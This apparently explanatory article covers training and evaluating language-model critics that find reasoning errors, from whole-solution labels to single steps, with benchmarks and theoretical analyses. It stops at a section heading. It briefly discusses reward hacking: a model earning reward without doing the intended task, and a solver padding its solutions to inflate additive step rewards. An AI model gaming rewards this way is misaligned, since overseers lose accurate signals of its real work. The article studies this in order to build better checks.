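# Training Language Model Critics to Find Reasoning Errors, from Whole Solutions to Single Steps

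## What a critic does and how finely it can judge

A critic is a language model that reads a problem and a proposed solution and reports what is wrong with the reasoning. A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and it writes by repeating that prediction. On a hard question, current models usually write out their working, called the trace, before they answer. Scalar critics return only a number. Written critics set out an analysis before giving a verdict.

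Developers train both solvers and critics in two main ways. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of chosen examples, which makes it more likely to produce similar text. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a program or another model gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

A small problem will do for most of the terms. Pens cost £3 each, an order of 5 or more gets £2 off, and Mira buys 6 and pays with a £20 note. The pens come to £18, the discount brings that to £16, and Mira's change is £4. Suppose a model writes this instead:

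1. 6 × 3 = 18.
2. The discount needs more than 5 pens, and 6 is more than 5.
3. It is £2 off each pen, so £12 off.
4. 18 − 12 = 6.
5. 20 − 6 = 14, so the change is £14.

Anyone who knows the answer can reject this solution without a critic. Comparing £14 with £4 gives an outcome label, which is a single label for the whole solution. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained early critics on such labels, using school problems not much harder than Mira's. They acknowledged that some solutions labelled correct would have reached the right answer through flawed reasoning.

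### Right answers from wrong reasoning

For example, a solver who forgets the discount and then miscalculates 20 − 18 as 4 also reaches the answer of £4.

How often real models make errors in solutions that reach the right answer depends a good deal on what counts as an error. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had mathematicians mark solutions written by open models of the time. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained an error on grade-school problems, compared with 51.8% on the hardest of the four problem sets, which is at Olympiad level. Those models are now old, and the markers could count a missing justification as an error.

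Newer models, judged by a narrower rule, look better. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 traces from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on very hard physics questions, and did not count a plausible claim as false merely because its support was incomplete. Of the 154 traces with a right answer, 24 contained a false step. Most of those steps were harmless: eight were in an exploratory branch or were repaired later, seven were side claims, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips too small to change the answer. The argument for the answer itself failed in only two traces. One of these concerned whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model correctly answered that the frequency falls, but its reason was a drop in amplitude, which is a different quantity. The frequency falls because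 the mute adds mass.

On questions of this kind, a right answer from a strong model is fair evidence that the main argument holds, but much weaker evidence that every line is true. Even the conclusion about the main argument needs some caution, because the people fixing the labels could see the reference answers, which may have made subtle errors easier to miss.

A model can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning for reasons other than luck. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examines traces that jump to a correct answer the preceding steps do not support. When models had to answer the problems behind such traces without any working, the correct answer was among their top candidates 83% of the time. The paper attributes much of this to models having memorised questions and answers from their training text, though some answers are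 also easy to guess. *GRACE* (2026), a test of reasoning over a supplied document, adds self-correction as another explanation. A model goes wrong, partly notices, and recovers, leaving the bad steps in the trace. In that test, 49.5% of traces with at least one step unfaithful to the document still ended in the right answer.

During training, a reward for the final answer is the same for a solution that reaches it by luck as for one with sound reasoning. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) credits this reward with taking models to the top of answer-based mathematics competitions within a year, but reports that the models still write invalid proofs and often accept invalid proofs as valid. A proof task may also have no final answer to check.

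### Who is going to check

The wider aim is scalable oversight, meaning effective supervision of AI systems that approach or exceed human ability, on tasks people find hard to judge. Judging is hard partly because it takes expertise and partly because there is so much to judge. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 machine-written mathematical manuscripts offering full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call this pollution in *The Industrialization of Noise*. They are not neutral, having argued since 1979 that a proof counts for little until people have absorbed it. One can reject that view and still accept their point that the number of qualified readers is limited.

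Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, start from the same shortage and build a critic, OSVerify, to ration expert time. It found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints they ran it on. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), which describes the same system, gives another reason to need a good critic. When automated agents build on each other's lemmas, a weak critic lets false ones accumulate until they ruin the run.

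There is also a safety argument for checking derivations. Yeadon and colleagues point out that a right answer with a bad derivation resembles reward hacking, where a model earns its reward without doing the intended task. In both cases the output looks acceptable but the process behind it is not, and a critic that checks only conclusions will pass it. The physics errors were ordinary mistakes that no model was trying to hide, though, so they give no estimate of how well critics would catch deliberately concealed ones.

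### Three senses of "finer"

Critics can be coarse or fine in at least three respects, and a gain in one need not bring a gain in another.

Critics differ in the size of the unit they judge. Cobbe and colleagues trained one critic to give a single score per solution and another to give a score after every token. OSVerify examines the whole solution, then splits it in two and keeps splitting the parts until they are small. If a critic judges steps, somebody has to decide where each step begins and ends. For example, steps 4 and 5 of the pen solution could just as well be one step. Zheng and colleagues found that the line breaks in model-written solutions divided some into fragments and others into long paragraphs with many parts, so they had another model re-divide the solutions before the experts marked them.

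Critics also differ in how much detail they report. A critic may return only a verdict, a location, a list of errors or an explanation. *MPBench* (2025), a test that includes images as well as text, has separate tasks for judging each step, finding the first error and finding all the errors. A grading prompt in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) goes further and calls for a short reason for each error, along with a sentence copied word for word from the solution.

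Critics also differ in how finely they score. Under the same prompt, a critic rates severity from 1 to 5 and confidence from 0 to 100. The two are separate because a critic can be certain that it has found a trivial error. Shao and colleagues use three levels: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed proof. Other critics give a probability.

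These can vary independently. A critic can read an entire solution at once and return the exact location of an error with a paragraph of explanation, while a critic that scores every token may give no reasons at all. A score of 0.37 is finer than the label "wrong", but for fixing Mira's bill it is more useful to know that step 3 applies the discount six times.

### The pen solution under different labels

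The outcome label marks the pen solution as wrong but doesn't show where it goes wrong. Yeadon and colleagues define the first error as the earliest step that commits to a false claim about the problem, the relevant physics or mathematics, or the trace's own earlier reasoning. Here that is step 2, which misquotes the offer: five pens are enough. This error doesn't affect the answer, because six pens qualify on either reading, so correcting only step 2 would still give Mira the wrong amount, £14.

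For this reason, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, asked their expert markers to continue past the first error. The markers separated fatal errors, which invalidate the whole argument, from minor ones ("recoverable" in the paper), which a local correction can repair without changing the main strategy. One example is a proof that a circle is the shortest curve enclosing a given area. Step 5 contains a minor error, a mixed-up sign convention. The error in step 9 is fatal because the proof concludes that the only candidate the calculation produced is the minimum, without showing that a minimum exists. A label marking only the first error would have identified the sign mistake and missed the fatal error. In the pen solution, the first fatal error is step 3.

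A critic can also invent an error, for instance by objecting that 6 × 3 is not 18. OSVerify sorts every suspected error into the three classes, which it calls "not real", "minor" and "substantial".

Steps 4 and 5 are hard to label. Their arithmetic is correct and each follows from what precedes it, so they are locally valid, but they belong to a calculation that has already gone wrong. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a solver who finds x = 2 when x is 3 and then does correct algebra with the 2. They see no clear answer to whether the later steps are correct, so they ask only for the earliest error. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, avoid the question by labelling prefixes. A prefix is everything from the start of the trace up to a given step, and it is wrong if it contains an error anywhere, so once one prefix is wrong, every longer one is too.

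| Step | Seriousness of error | Local validity | Prefix ending here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 6 × 3 = 18 | none | valid | correct |
| 2. "More than 5 pens" | minor | misquotes the offer | correct, if only the conclusion counts |
| 3. £2 off each pen | fatal | contradicts the offer | wrong |
| 4. 18 − 12 = 6 | no new error | valid | wrong |
| 5. 20 − 6 = 14 | no new error | valid | wrong |

The entry for the second prefix is debatable. Jia and colleagues call a step erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow, and step 2's conclusion, that Mira's order earns the discount, is true. A stricter marker would count the misquoted rule as a false conclusion too, and treat the solution as wrong from step 2 onward. Rollout labels instead estimate the chance of still reaching the correct answer, £4, by finishing the solution from a given step many times and counting how often the answer is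 right.

A good written critique doesn't need these conventions. It might read: "Step 2 misstates the offer, since five pens are enough to qualify, but the mistake makes no difference here. Step 3 takes £2 off every pen, but the offer is £2 off the whole order. The bill should be £16 and the change £4. The arithmetic in steps 4 and 5 is correct but starts from a wrong figure."

How serious an error is depends partly on the argument around it. If Mira had bought exactly five pens, the slip in step 2 would have lost her the discount and been fatal. Seriousness also depends on the solution's purpose. Nie and colleagues note that an error acceptable in a proof sketch could cause a severe accident in production. Tests differ in how they treat minor errors. If step 3 were corrected but step 2 left alone, the solution would end at £4 with one minor error. It would score 0.5 under Shao and colleagues'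 rubric, and OSVerify is designed to pass it. Kong and colleagues count a proof as correct only if it has neither fatal nor minor errors, so a critic in their test should reject this solution. These differences are one reason scores from different tests are hard to compare.

### Scoring the critic

Two rates describe how well a critic's verdicts match the labels. The true positive rate is the share of valid solutions it accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of flawed solutions it rejects. (Some papers, Yeadon and colleagues' among them, treat the error as the thing to detect and so swap the two.)

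A critic can have high accuracy and still be useless. If 80 of 100 solutions are valid and 20 are flawed, a critic that accepts everything is right 80 times. A critic that accepts 64 of the valid solutions and rejects 14 of the flawed ones is right only 78 times, even though it catches most of the flawed solutions and the first critic catches none. Nie and colleagues observe that when valid solutions are rare, a critic can get high accuracy by rejecting everything.

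The usual remedy is the harmonic mean of the two rates:

2 × (true positive rate × true negative rate) ÷ (true positive rate + true negative rate)

The critic that accepts everything has rates of 100% and 0%, so its harmonic mean is 0, while its ordinary average is 50%. The other critic has rates of 80% and 70%, which give a harmonic mean of about 75%. Zheng and colleagues call the harmonic mean of the two rates the F1 score, and Kong and colleagues call it Balanced F1.

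Some real critics accept too many flawed solutions, and others reject too many correct ones. In Kong and colleagues' test, the open model gpt-oss-120b accepted 95.2% of valid proofs but rejected only 38.7% of flawed ones, for a harmonic mean of 55.0%. Among the critics Yeadon and colleagues tried, DeepSeek V4 Flash caught 97.2% of the traces containing an error, which would put it first in any ranking by errors caught. But it flagged nearly everything and passed only 7.8% of the clean traces, so its harmonic mean works out at about 14%.

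A critic can also be right to reject a solution but for the wrong reason. Zheng and colleagues therefore require the critic to identify the step where the error occurs. Kong and colleagues report the rates twice, once for the verdict alone and once giving credit only when the critic's reasons and error locations also match the experts'.

The harmonic mean treats the two rates alike, but a user may not want that when valid solutions are scarce, because losing one may be worse than reading several bad ones. Nie and colleagues therefore cap the share of valid solutions a critic may reject, then maximize the share of flawed ones it rejects. Suppose 5% of candidates are valid and the critic accepts 95% of those. Experts read 11 solutions for every valid one they find if the critic rejects half of the flawed candidates, and three if it rejects 90% of them.

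## Mathematical analyses of what finer labels can gain

The credit assignment problem is to work out which steps are responsible for a result, such as Mira's £14 change. A label on step 3 solves it directly. Without step labels, the learner has to compare many solutions to find that those taking £2 off every pen tend to fail. Theorists disagree about how many solutions that comparison needs.

### How the signal from an early step fades

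*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) argues that the number grows exponentially with the distance between the step and the answer. The paper treats a trace like a production line with a single test at the end. Because later steps can introduce errors or correct earlier ones, the final result becomes weaker evidence of whether a solution began well as more steps follow.

Suppose a partial solution is either sound or flawed, and each later step has a 5% chance of switching it from one to the other. After ten steps, solutions that started sound succeed 35 percentage points more often than those that started flawed. After fifty steps, the gap is half a point. The number of outcomes needed to detect a gap grows roughly as one over its square, which gives about 8 at ten steps, 38,000 at fifty and 1.4 billion at a hundred.

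Emadi's general bound, for a step with k steps still to come, is

n ≥ (1 − ε)² ÷ (ηᵏ × Δ²)

Here n is the number of outcomes and ε is the tolerated error (the false alarm rate plus the miss rate). Δ² measures how much a good and a bad step differ in their immediate effect, and η is the largest share of that difference that can survive each later step. In the example above, η is 0.81. Solving for k gives the critical horizon, the furthest back that n outcomes can reach:

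k ≤ ln(nΔ² ÷ (1 − ε)²) ÷ ln(1/η)

With Δ² = 0.1, a million outcomes reach back about 110 steps if η is 0.9 but only 32 if η is 0.7. Doubling the number of outcomes adds fewer than seven steps if η is 0.9 and about two if η is 0.7.

Even if this argument is correct, it supports occasional labels rather than a label on every step. A check partway through a trace restarts the signal's decay, and even spacing is best if every step blurs the signal equally. With a horizon of 32, a 100-step trace needs three intermediate checks, at steps 25, 50 and 75.

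Nobody has shown where the horizon lies for a real solver. Emadi confirms the decay formula on artificial chains built with a chosen η, and the value of 0.7 for a reasoning model comes from an invented table of probabilities. The decay rate also depends on how good the solver is, and the horizon is further away for better solvers. Suppose any wrong step makes the whole solution fail. With 50 steps to go, a solver that gets 99% of steps right will succeed 61% of the time after a valid step and never after an invalid one, so a handful of outcomes would be enough to distinguish a valid step from an invalid one. A solver that gets 95% of steps right will succeed only 8% of the time after a valid step.

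A more basic limitation of the proof is that it concerns a test that receives only pass-or-fail results, whereas a critic also reads the solution. A critic that has learned to recognise a misapplied discount from errors near the end of traces may well recognise one near the beginning. The theorem therefore does not establish a limit on what a critic can learn from outcome labels and text together.

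Emadi also doubts that sampling many continuations helps much, because their results are correlated. In a test on grade-school problems, 16 continuations gave only as much information as 2.2 independent ones. This is less of a problem for rollout labels, because separately sampled continuations are independent once the partial solution is fixed, and any error they all inherit from it is part of what the label should measure. However, the gap they are used to detect may still be very small.

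### Adding step scores or multiplying them

Emadi distinguishes two ways to combine step labels. The additive objective is the expected number of valid steps, and the multiplicative objective is the probability that every step is valid. If errors are independent, the first is the sum of the steps' probabilities of being valid, and the second is their product. A 100-step solution in which each step has a 99% chance of being valid then has an expected 99 valid steps, but only a 37% chance of being valid throughout.

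That contrast is striking but doesn't make the two objectives disagree about which solution is better. Among solutions of equal length with uniform confidence, whichever has the higher sum also has the higher product. They can disagree when the doubt is concentrated in one place, as with these two ten-step solutions:

| Probability that each step is valid | Expected valid steps | Probability that all are valid |
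|---|---|---|
| Nine steps at 99%, one at 30% | 9.21 | 27% |
| Ten steps at 90% | 9.00 | 35% |

The sum is higher for the solution containing a step that is probably wrong. Each trivial extra step also adds nearly a full point, so if developers train a solver on the sum, it may learn to hack the reward by padding its solutions.

Under the product, a critic that gives 97% to every step of a flawless 100-step proof gives the whole proof only about 5%. Training on the product is also slow. For a solver that gets 95% of steps right over 100 steps, the learning signal is about 0.6% of what the sum would provide. Emadi suggests starting with the sum and shifting weight to the product as the solver improves. The product is also the right target only if every step matters. Many of the false steps in the previous section's physics traces were side claims or abandoned branches, and the product would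 penalize those solutions along with the truly unsound ones.

Emadi's evidence that the mismatch occurs in practice is weak. Among 50 model-written traces, eight had a wrong final answer although an automatic checker had passed at least 80% of their steps. But in six of those eight, the checker had passed every step, so the checker itself was at fault, and multiplying its scores would have approved these traces too.

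### The case for learning from outcomes

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, reach almost the opposite conclusion. They start from a fixed collection of solutions, each with one total reward, and assume that each total is the sum of hidden step rewards. They then fit a function that scores single steps so that the summed scores match each solution's total, and use these scores in place of the hidden rewards.

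The proof shows that, to the extent that different solutions pass through the same intermediate points, the fitted function can't overrate the first half of a solution, underrate the second, and still get the totals right. Suppose beginnings A and B both arrive at the same equation, and endings X and Y both continue from it. If the totals are 0.9 for AX, 0.4 for BX, 0.7 for AY and 0.2 for BY, then we can tell without any step labels that A is worth 0.5 more than B, whichever ending follows.

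In general, the error in predicting how well a new solver will do is at most proportional to

√(H³ × C × log(M/δ) ÷ n)

where H is the number of steps, n is the number of solutions, M is the number of candidate scoring functions (one of which has to be the true one) and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. C stands for coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new solver takes a particular step at a particular point and how often the solver behind the data did. If the new solver relies on a move that hardly ever appears in the data, C is large and the guarantee is poor.

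"Not much harder" is also a loose standard. Under the bound, the data requirement can grow with the cube of the length, and Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge that they may not have removed all such factors. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, correctly points out that step labels could therefore still need several times fewer examples. The thesis puts the saving at H ÷ ln H for an H-step solution, or 6.7 times for 20 steps. That figure doesn't follow from the thesis's two bounds, because both grow in proportion to H apart from logarithms, so their ratio depends on H only through logarithms.

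Using a rollout label, the estimated chance of success after a step, directly as that step's reward can rank a wrong solution above a correct one. Take two three-step solutions to a problem that the solver gets right half the time. In the correct one, the estimate falls to 20%, rises to 30% and ends at 100%. In the wrong one, it goes to 90%, then 80%, then 0%. Adding up the estimates gives 1.5 for the correct solution and 1.7 for the wrong one. Adding up the changes at each step, starting from 50%, gives +0.5 and −0.5, which ranks the correct solution higher. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that rewarding the change, known as the advantage, leaves the best strategy the same, and they construct a problem where rewarding the estimate itself loses at least a third of the maximum reward.

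### Why the two results differ

Emadi attributes the disagreement to coverage and argues that C grows exponentially with length in deep reasoning. This argument has some merit for language models. When a model writes token by token, its state is the whole text so far, so two beginnings with different wording never reach the same state, even if they reach the same equation, and A can't be compared with B. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie concede that in this setting their condition essentially becomes coverage of entire traces. For example, if a new solver is 10% more likely than the old one to take each step of some 100-step trace, it is about 14,000 times more likely to write the whole trace.

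Emadi restores the shared points by treating different wordings of the same equation as one state, but this requires deciding which wordings are equivalent.

Poor coverage doesn't by itself favour step labels, because standard guarantees for learning from step rewards also get worse as C grows.

The two papers also have different goals, and for critics this difference seems to matter more. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie want a solver that earns a high total reward, while Emadi wants to know whether a particular step was valid. In the example with 5% switching, a flaw fifty steps before the end changes the success rate by half a percentage point. A solver trained to get answers right loses almost nothing by overlooking that flaw, but a critic that overlooks it has failed to find bad reasoning, which is its job. The assumption that the total reward is a sum of step rewards hides this difference, because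 a pass-or-fail grade counts as a sum in which only the last step earns anything. The fitted step rewards can therefore be perfectly accurate and contain no information about whether the earlier steps were valid.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study learners that choose what to try next. Under a related coverage condition, learning from totals is again nearly as efficient as learning from step rewards. Without that condition, the gap can be exponential even in two-step problems. In the problems they construct, a learner that sees only totals needs a number of attempts exponential in d, the number of dimensions of the reward function, while a learner that sees step rewards can succeed with on the order of d² attempts.

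A critic may also work out the quality of the steps without step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses critics that write out their analysis and are trained only on verdicts about whole solutions. Its theorems imply that the written analysis must carry information about the steps if the verdicts are accurate, the outcome is hard to guess from the solution without that analysis, and the outcome depends closely on whether the steps are correct. The last condition is doubtful where right answers often follow from bad steps, as they did on the Olympiad-level problems in the previous section. Outcome labels based on whether the whole proof is sound would fit the theorems better than labels based on its final answer.

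### The price of checking more often

All of this concerns labels for training, but finer judgement also takes extra computation each time a critic is used. *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi, 2026) models this overhead. Its framework, GRACE, is unrelated to the document-reasoning test of the same name. A solver writes several candidate solutions, a critic scores them, and the system selects the highest-scoring one. Granularity here means how often the critic checks, from g = 0 (only the finished solution) to g = 1 (every step).

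If writing a candidate costs G, one final check costs c₀ and checking every step adds c₁, then each candidate costs G + c₀ + c₁g. A budget B therefore buys

N = B ÷ (G + c₀ + c₁g)

candidates. With G = 9, c₀ = 1, c₁ = 10 and B = 120, that is 12 candidates with a final check only, 8 with a check on every second step and 6 with a check on every step.

The paper's formula for the chance of success, 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ × (1 − s), is harder to accept. Here N is the number of candidates, p is the chance that a single candidate is right, and s is the chance that the critic picks a right one. If p is 10%, then 12 candidates include at least one right solution 72% of the time. No critic can do better than that, but the formula gives 86% when s is 50%.

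A simpler rule avoids the problem. Let the critic accept or reject each candidate, with the same accuracy on right and wrong ones, and choose at random among those it accepts (or among all of them if it accepts none). With p still at 10%:

| Checking | Critic's accuracy | Candidates | Chance that any is right | Chance of choosing a right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished solution only | 80% | 12 | 72% | 30% |
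| Every second step | 85% | 8 | 57% | 34% |
| Every step | 90% | 6 | 47% | 35% |
| Every step, no gain in accuracy | 80% | 6 | 47% | 26% |

Checking every step has to raise accuracy from 80% to about 85% to break even. But if half of all candidates are right, going from 12 candidates to 6 loses only about one percentage point, and almost any gain in accuracy makes up for the loss.

Accuracy need not rise with g, although Krasniqi and colleagues assume that it always does. If a critic wrongly objects to 2% of valid steps and rejects any solution in which it finds an error, it will reject 45% of fully valid 30-step solutions. A critic that reads the whole solution before judging may also see that an odd-looking step is justified later.

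Their own results give some reason for doubt. On easy competition problems, checking every step did worse than checking only the finished solution, scoring 85.7% against 88.3% with a small budget and 87.4% against 89.7% with a large one. (This table contradicts the text, which has step checking ahead everywhere at the large budget.) The solver got more than 70% of individual attempts right, so a shortage of correct candidates can't explain the deficit at the large budget. The step critic was probably worse at choosing among them. The two setups also used different critics and different search methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of granularity. On hard problems, step checking was ahead by 2.6 points with the small budget and 7.7 points with the large one.

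The paper's remedy is to estimate how hard each problem is and set g accordingly. This scored 78.5% on a set of 500 competition problems, against 76.1% for the best fixed setting. The paper reports a larger gain of 3.4 points on the AIME, a competition for strong school students, but with 30 problems that is one extra problem solved.

The model also leaves out a major advantage of checking midway, that a search can abandon a bad candidate before generating the rest of it. The added compute also need not grow linearly with the number of checks. Some scalar critics can score every step in a single reading, while a written critic that rereads the solution at each check needs more compute each time. VG-Search, a search method with an adjustable checking interval, makes it possible to measure these trade-offs directly.

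### What the formulas take as given

These analyses all assume how accurate the critic is, so they can't establish it. Emadi allows for imperfect checks by subtracting a known penalty. Guo multiplies the supposed advantage of step labels by (1 − 2e)², where e is the share of labels that are wrong, so an error rate of 20% removes nearly two-thirds of that advantage. Both corrections treat mistakes as random, but a critic that shares a blind spot with the solver will make the same mistake every time, and more data won't average it out.

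These analyses also assume that a solution is already divided into steps, each clearly valid or invalid. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) derives how many traces a critic needs to learn from when the first faulty step in each flawed trace is marked. One of its results gives a stronger guarantee, that the critic never accepts a faulty trace, but requires the set of possible steps to be finite.

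Mira's bill shows how much the score can depend on the definition. If each step is judged locally, only step 3 fails and the additive score is 4 out of 5. Counting correct prefixes instead gives 2. A marker who objects to the misquoted offer in step 2 would lower these scores to 3 and 1. Merging steps 4 and 5 changes the count again. The multiplicative score stays at zero in every case, but the stricter marker would also give zero to a solution whose only fault was step 2.

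## Expert-marked tests of finding where reasoning goes wrong

Researchers measure a critic's accuracy by comparing the errors it finds in solutions with the errors people have already marked in them. The result also depends on who wrote the solutions, who marked them and what the markers agreed to call an error.

### Finding an error and fixing it

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIG-Bench Mistake, an early test of this kind. It contains 2,186 traces by Google's PaLM 2 on five kinds of puzzle, including sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as they change places and closing nested brackets. Mistakes in these puzzles are easy to recognise, so the markers needed no expertise. A program marked most of the bracket puzzles. At least three people read each of the other traces as far as its first wrong step. They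 agreed almost perfectly, and the test uses the majority label.

A critic was right only if it named the exact step of the first error or correctly reported that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9%, when it judged each step in a separate call. It got 39.8% when it read the whole trace at once and named a step. But when judging step by step, critics also found fault with more of the flawless traces. Tyen and colleagues suspect that each extra call gives the critic another chance to report an error that isn't there. Overall accuracy partly obscures this problem because flawless traces make up only about a fifth of the test.

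To test correction separately, the researchers had PaLM 2 repair its own traces. They kept everything before the marked error, had the model rewrite the faulty step until it produced something different, up to eight times, and let it continue to a new answer. This corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle. Restarting from a random step corrected between 5% and 22%, so knowing the error's location helped more than a second try alone. The researchers didn't tell the model what was wrong with the step, so the experiment doesn't show that it understood its mistakes.

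Repair can also turn a right answer wrong when the reasoning behind it contains an error. On the object-tracking puzzle, this happened to 3 of 45 right answers. From that rate, Tyen and colleagues calculate that repair would raise a solver with 50% accuracy to 68.6% but lower one with 99% accuracy to 92.8%. Three traces are too few to support this forecast, and a solver with 99% accuracy would presumably make fewer errors on the way to its right answers. Still, repair is riskier for a strong solver because most of its answers are already right. In simulations where some of the error locations were wrong, gains outweighed losses on most of the puzzles once 60–70% of the locations were right, but no critic was that accurate overall.

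### Naming the first error

Competition mathematics is much harder to mark than word sorting. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues recruited experts with doctoral-level training. Even they hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so they worked with reference solutions. The test has 3,400 solutions by twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families, 400 of them to grade-school problems and 1,000 to problems from each of three harder sets. The experts looked for the earliest step with a wrong calculation, an invalid deduction, a misused concept or a gap that affects the solution's validity.

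Three experts marked each solution, and if they disagreed, a fourth and fifth joined until three gave the same answer. The test excluded the roughly 30% of solutions that never got three matching answers. In the hardest set, the first three experts agreed on 47.8% of the flawed solutions that were kept, and on 80.1% of the correct ones. The excluded solutions probably include many whose first error is hard to locate, so a critic is likely to score lower on unfiltered solutions than on this test.

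The critic returns either the number of the first wrong step or −1 for "all correct". On the set called MATH, GPT-4o named the right step in 323 of 594 flawed solutions (54.4%) and passed 311 of 406 correct ones (76.6%). Its score is the harmonic mean:

2 × 54.4 × 76.6 ÷ (54.4 + 76.6) = 63.6

Llama 3.3 70B located 43.3% of the errors and passed 94.6% of the correct solutions. It has the higher ordinary average, 69.0 against 65.5, but the lower harmonic mean, 59.4. The rate for flawed solutions is also stricter than a true negative rate, because the critic must identify the labeled step. If the error in Mira's bill is labeled at step 2, a critic that objects to step 3 gets no credit.

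Averaged over the four sets, GPT-4o scored 61.9 and o1-mini, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 87.9. The scalar critics then available scored between 26.6 and 42.1 and did poorly on harder problems. Skywork-PRM-7B scored 70.8 on grade-school problems but only 21.0 on the hardest set. Zheng and colleagues trained their own scalar critic on the human step labels of PRM800K, and it scored 56.5.

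Scalar critics have improved since, though not by much lately. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, from January 2025, scores 78.3, and *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) still found a Qwen2.5-Math-PRM strongest overall among the scalar critics it compared. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that a critic trained without step labels beat a prompted model by 8 to 14 points, and again finds flawed solutions harder to judge than correct ones.

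### Marking every section or step

ProcessBench solutions average fewer than nine steps. Reasoning models produce much longer traces, which include trial attempts, doubts about earlier steps and fresh starts. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeltaBench, which contains 1,236 such traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The traces cover mathematics, programming, the natural sciences and general reasoning, and average 4,418 tokens. Marking every line would have taken too long, so GPT-4 first grouped the lines into sections, about 16 per trace, each covering one sub-task. Markers with master's or doctoral degrees then labelled every section, at a cost of about $15 per trace.

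A critic has to list all the flawed sections. Precision is the share of the sections it lists that really are flawed, and recall is the share of the flawed sections that it lists. The score for one trace is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

and the final score is the average over traces. If sections 4 and 9 are flawed and the critic lists 4, 5 and 6, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4.

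That is close to the best result, GPT-4 Turbo's 40.8%, which came with a recall of 57% and a precision of 37%. Reasoning models had no advantage here, with o1-preview scoring 27.0% and o1-mini, which was far ahead on ProcessBench, scoring 19.9%. Critics that write out their judgments did worse as traces grew longer. Scalar critics held steady but scored lower overall, with a best of 29.2%. The choice of cut-off could explain some of their lower scores, because He and colleagues counted a section as flagged when its score was more than one standard deviation below the critic's average.

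A critic's score can depend as much on the protocol as on the critic. GPT-4o scored 30.9% in the original paper, but *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026), a survey, lists it at 48.7% under a protocol that takes the harmonic mean of the rates for correct and flawed parts.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) again covers single steps, but in solutions from stronger models. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 exam-style solutions to 80 recent Olympiad-level problems, most of them open-ended. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps. They failed a step if it used a claim without enough support or followed from an earlier mistake. Steps 4 and 5 of the pen solution would therefore fail, even though their arithmetic is correct. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions had no failed step.

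The table gives harmonic means for three tasks. In the whole-solution task, a solution counts as wrong if any of its steps is wrong, so the critic's verdict can match the experts' even when the two place the error in different steps.

| Critic | Every step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
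| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (scalar) | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

GPT-5 scores about 20 points higher at judging whole solutions than at locating errors. The weakest critics accept nearly every step. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 58.0 on ProcessBench but scores far lower here, because the marking is stricter and the mathematics is harder. For example, one critic accepted a general claim that the solver had proved for only one input.

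The scalar critic's score of 37.3 on finding first errors is weak, but well above chance. Someone who flagged half the solutions at random, and picked one of nine steps at random in each, would pass 50% of the correct solutions but locate under 6% of the errors, for a score of about 10. Pandit and colleagues describe 37.3 as well below random guessing, which they put at 50, but that is the wrong baseline for a location task.

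The every-step score also needs care, because one mistake can cause several later steps to be marked wrong. If an error at step 4 makes every step through step 9 wrong, whether a critic notices that one error can decide all six labels. The 1,860 steps are therefore far from 1,860 independent trials. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) goes further and treats every step after the first error in ProcessBench as wrong, though it acknowledges that this may not reflect how reasoning works.

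When a stricter prompt required critics to give a verdict on every step, and the first "no" counted as their location for the error, GPT-5's score rose from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8, but Kimi K2's fell from 31.4 to 23.3. Pandit and colleagues suggest that the format makes critics look more closely at each step, which helps only those able to judge the steps. Longer thinking raised gpt-oss-120b's score on the every-step task from 61.5 to 74.6. Majority votes over as many as 16 quick judgements by the smaller gpt-oss-20b made almost no difference.

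### Saying what the error is

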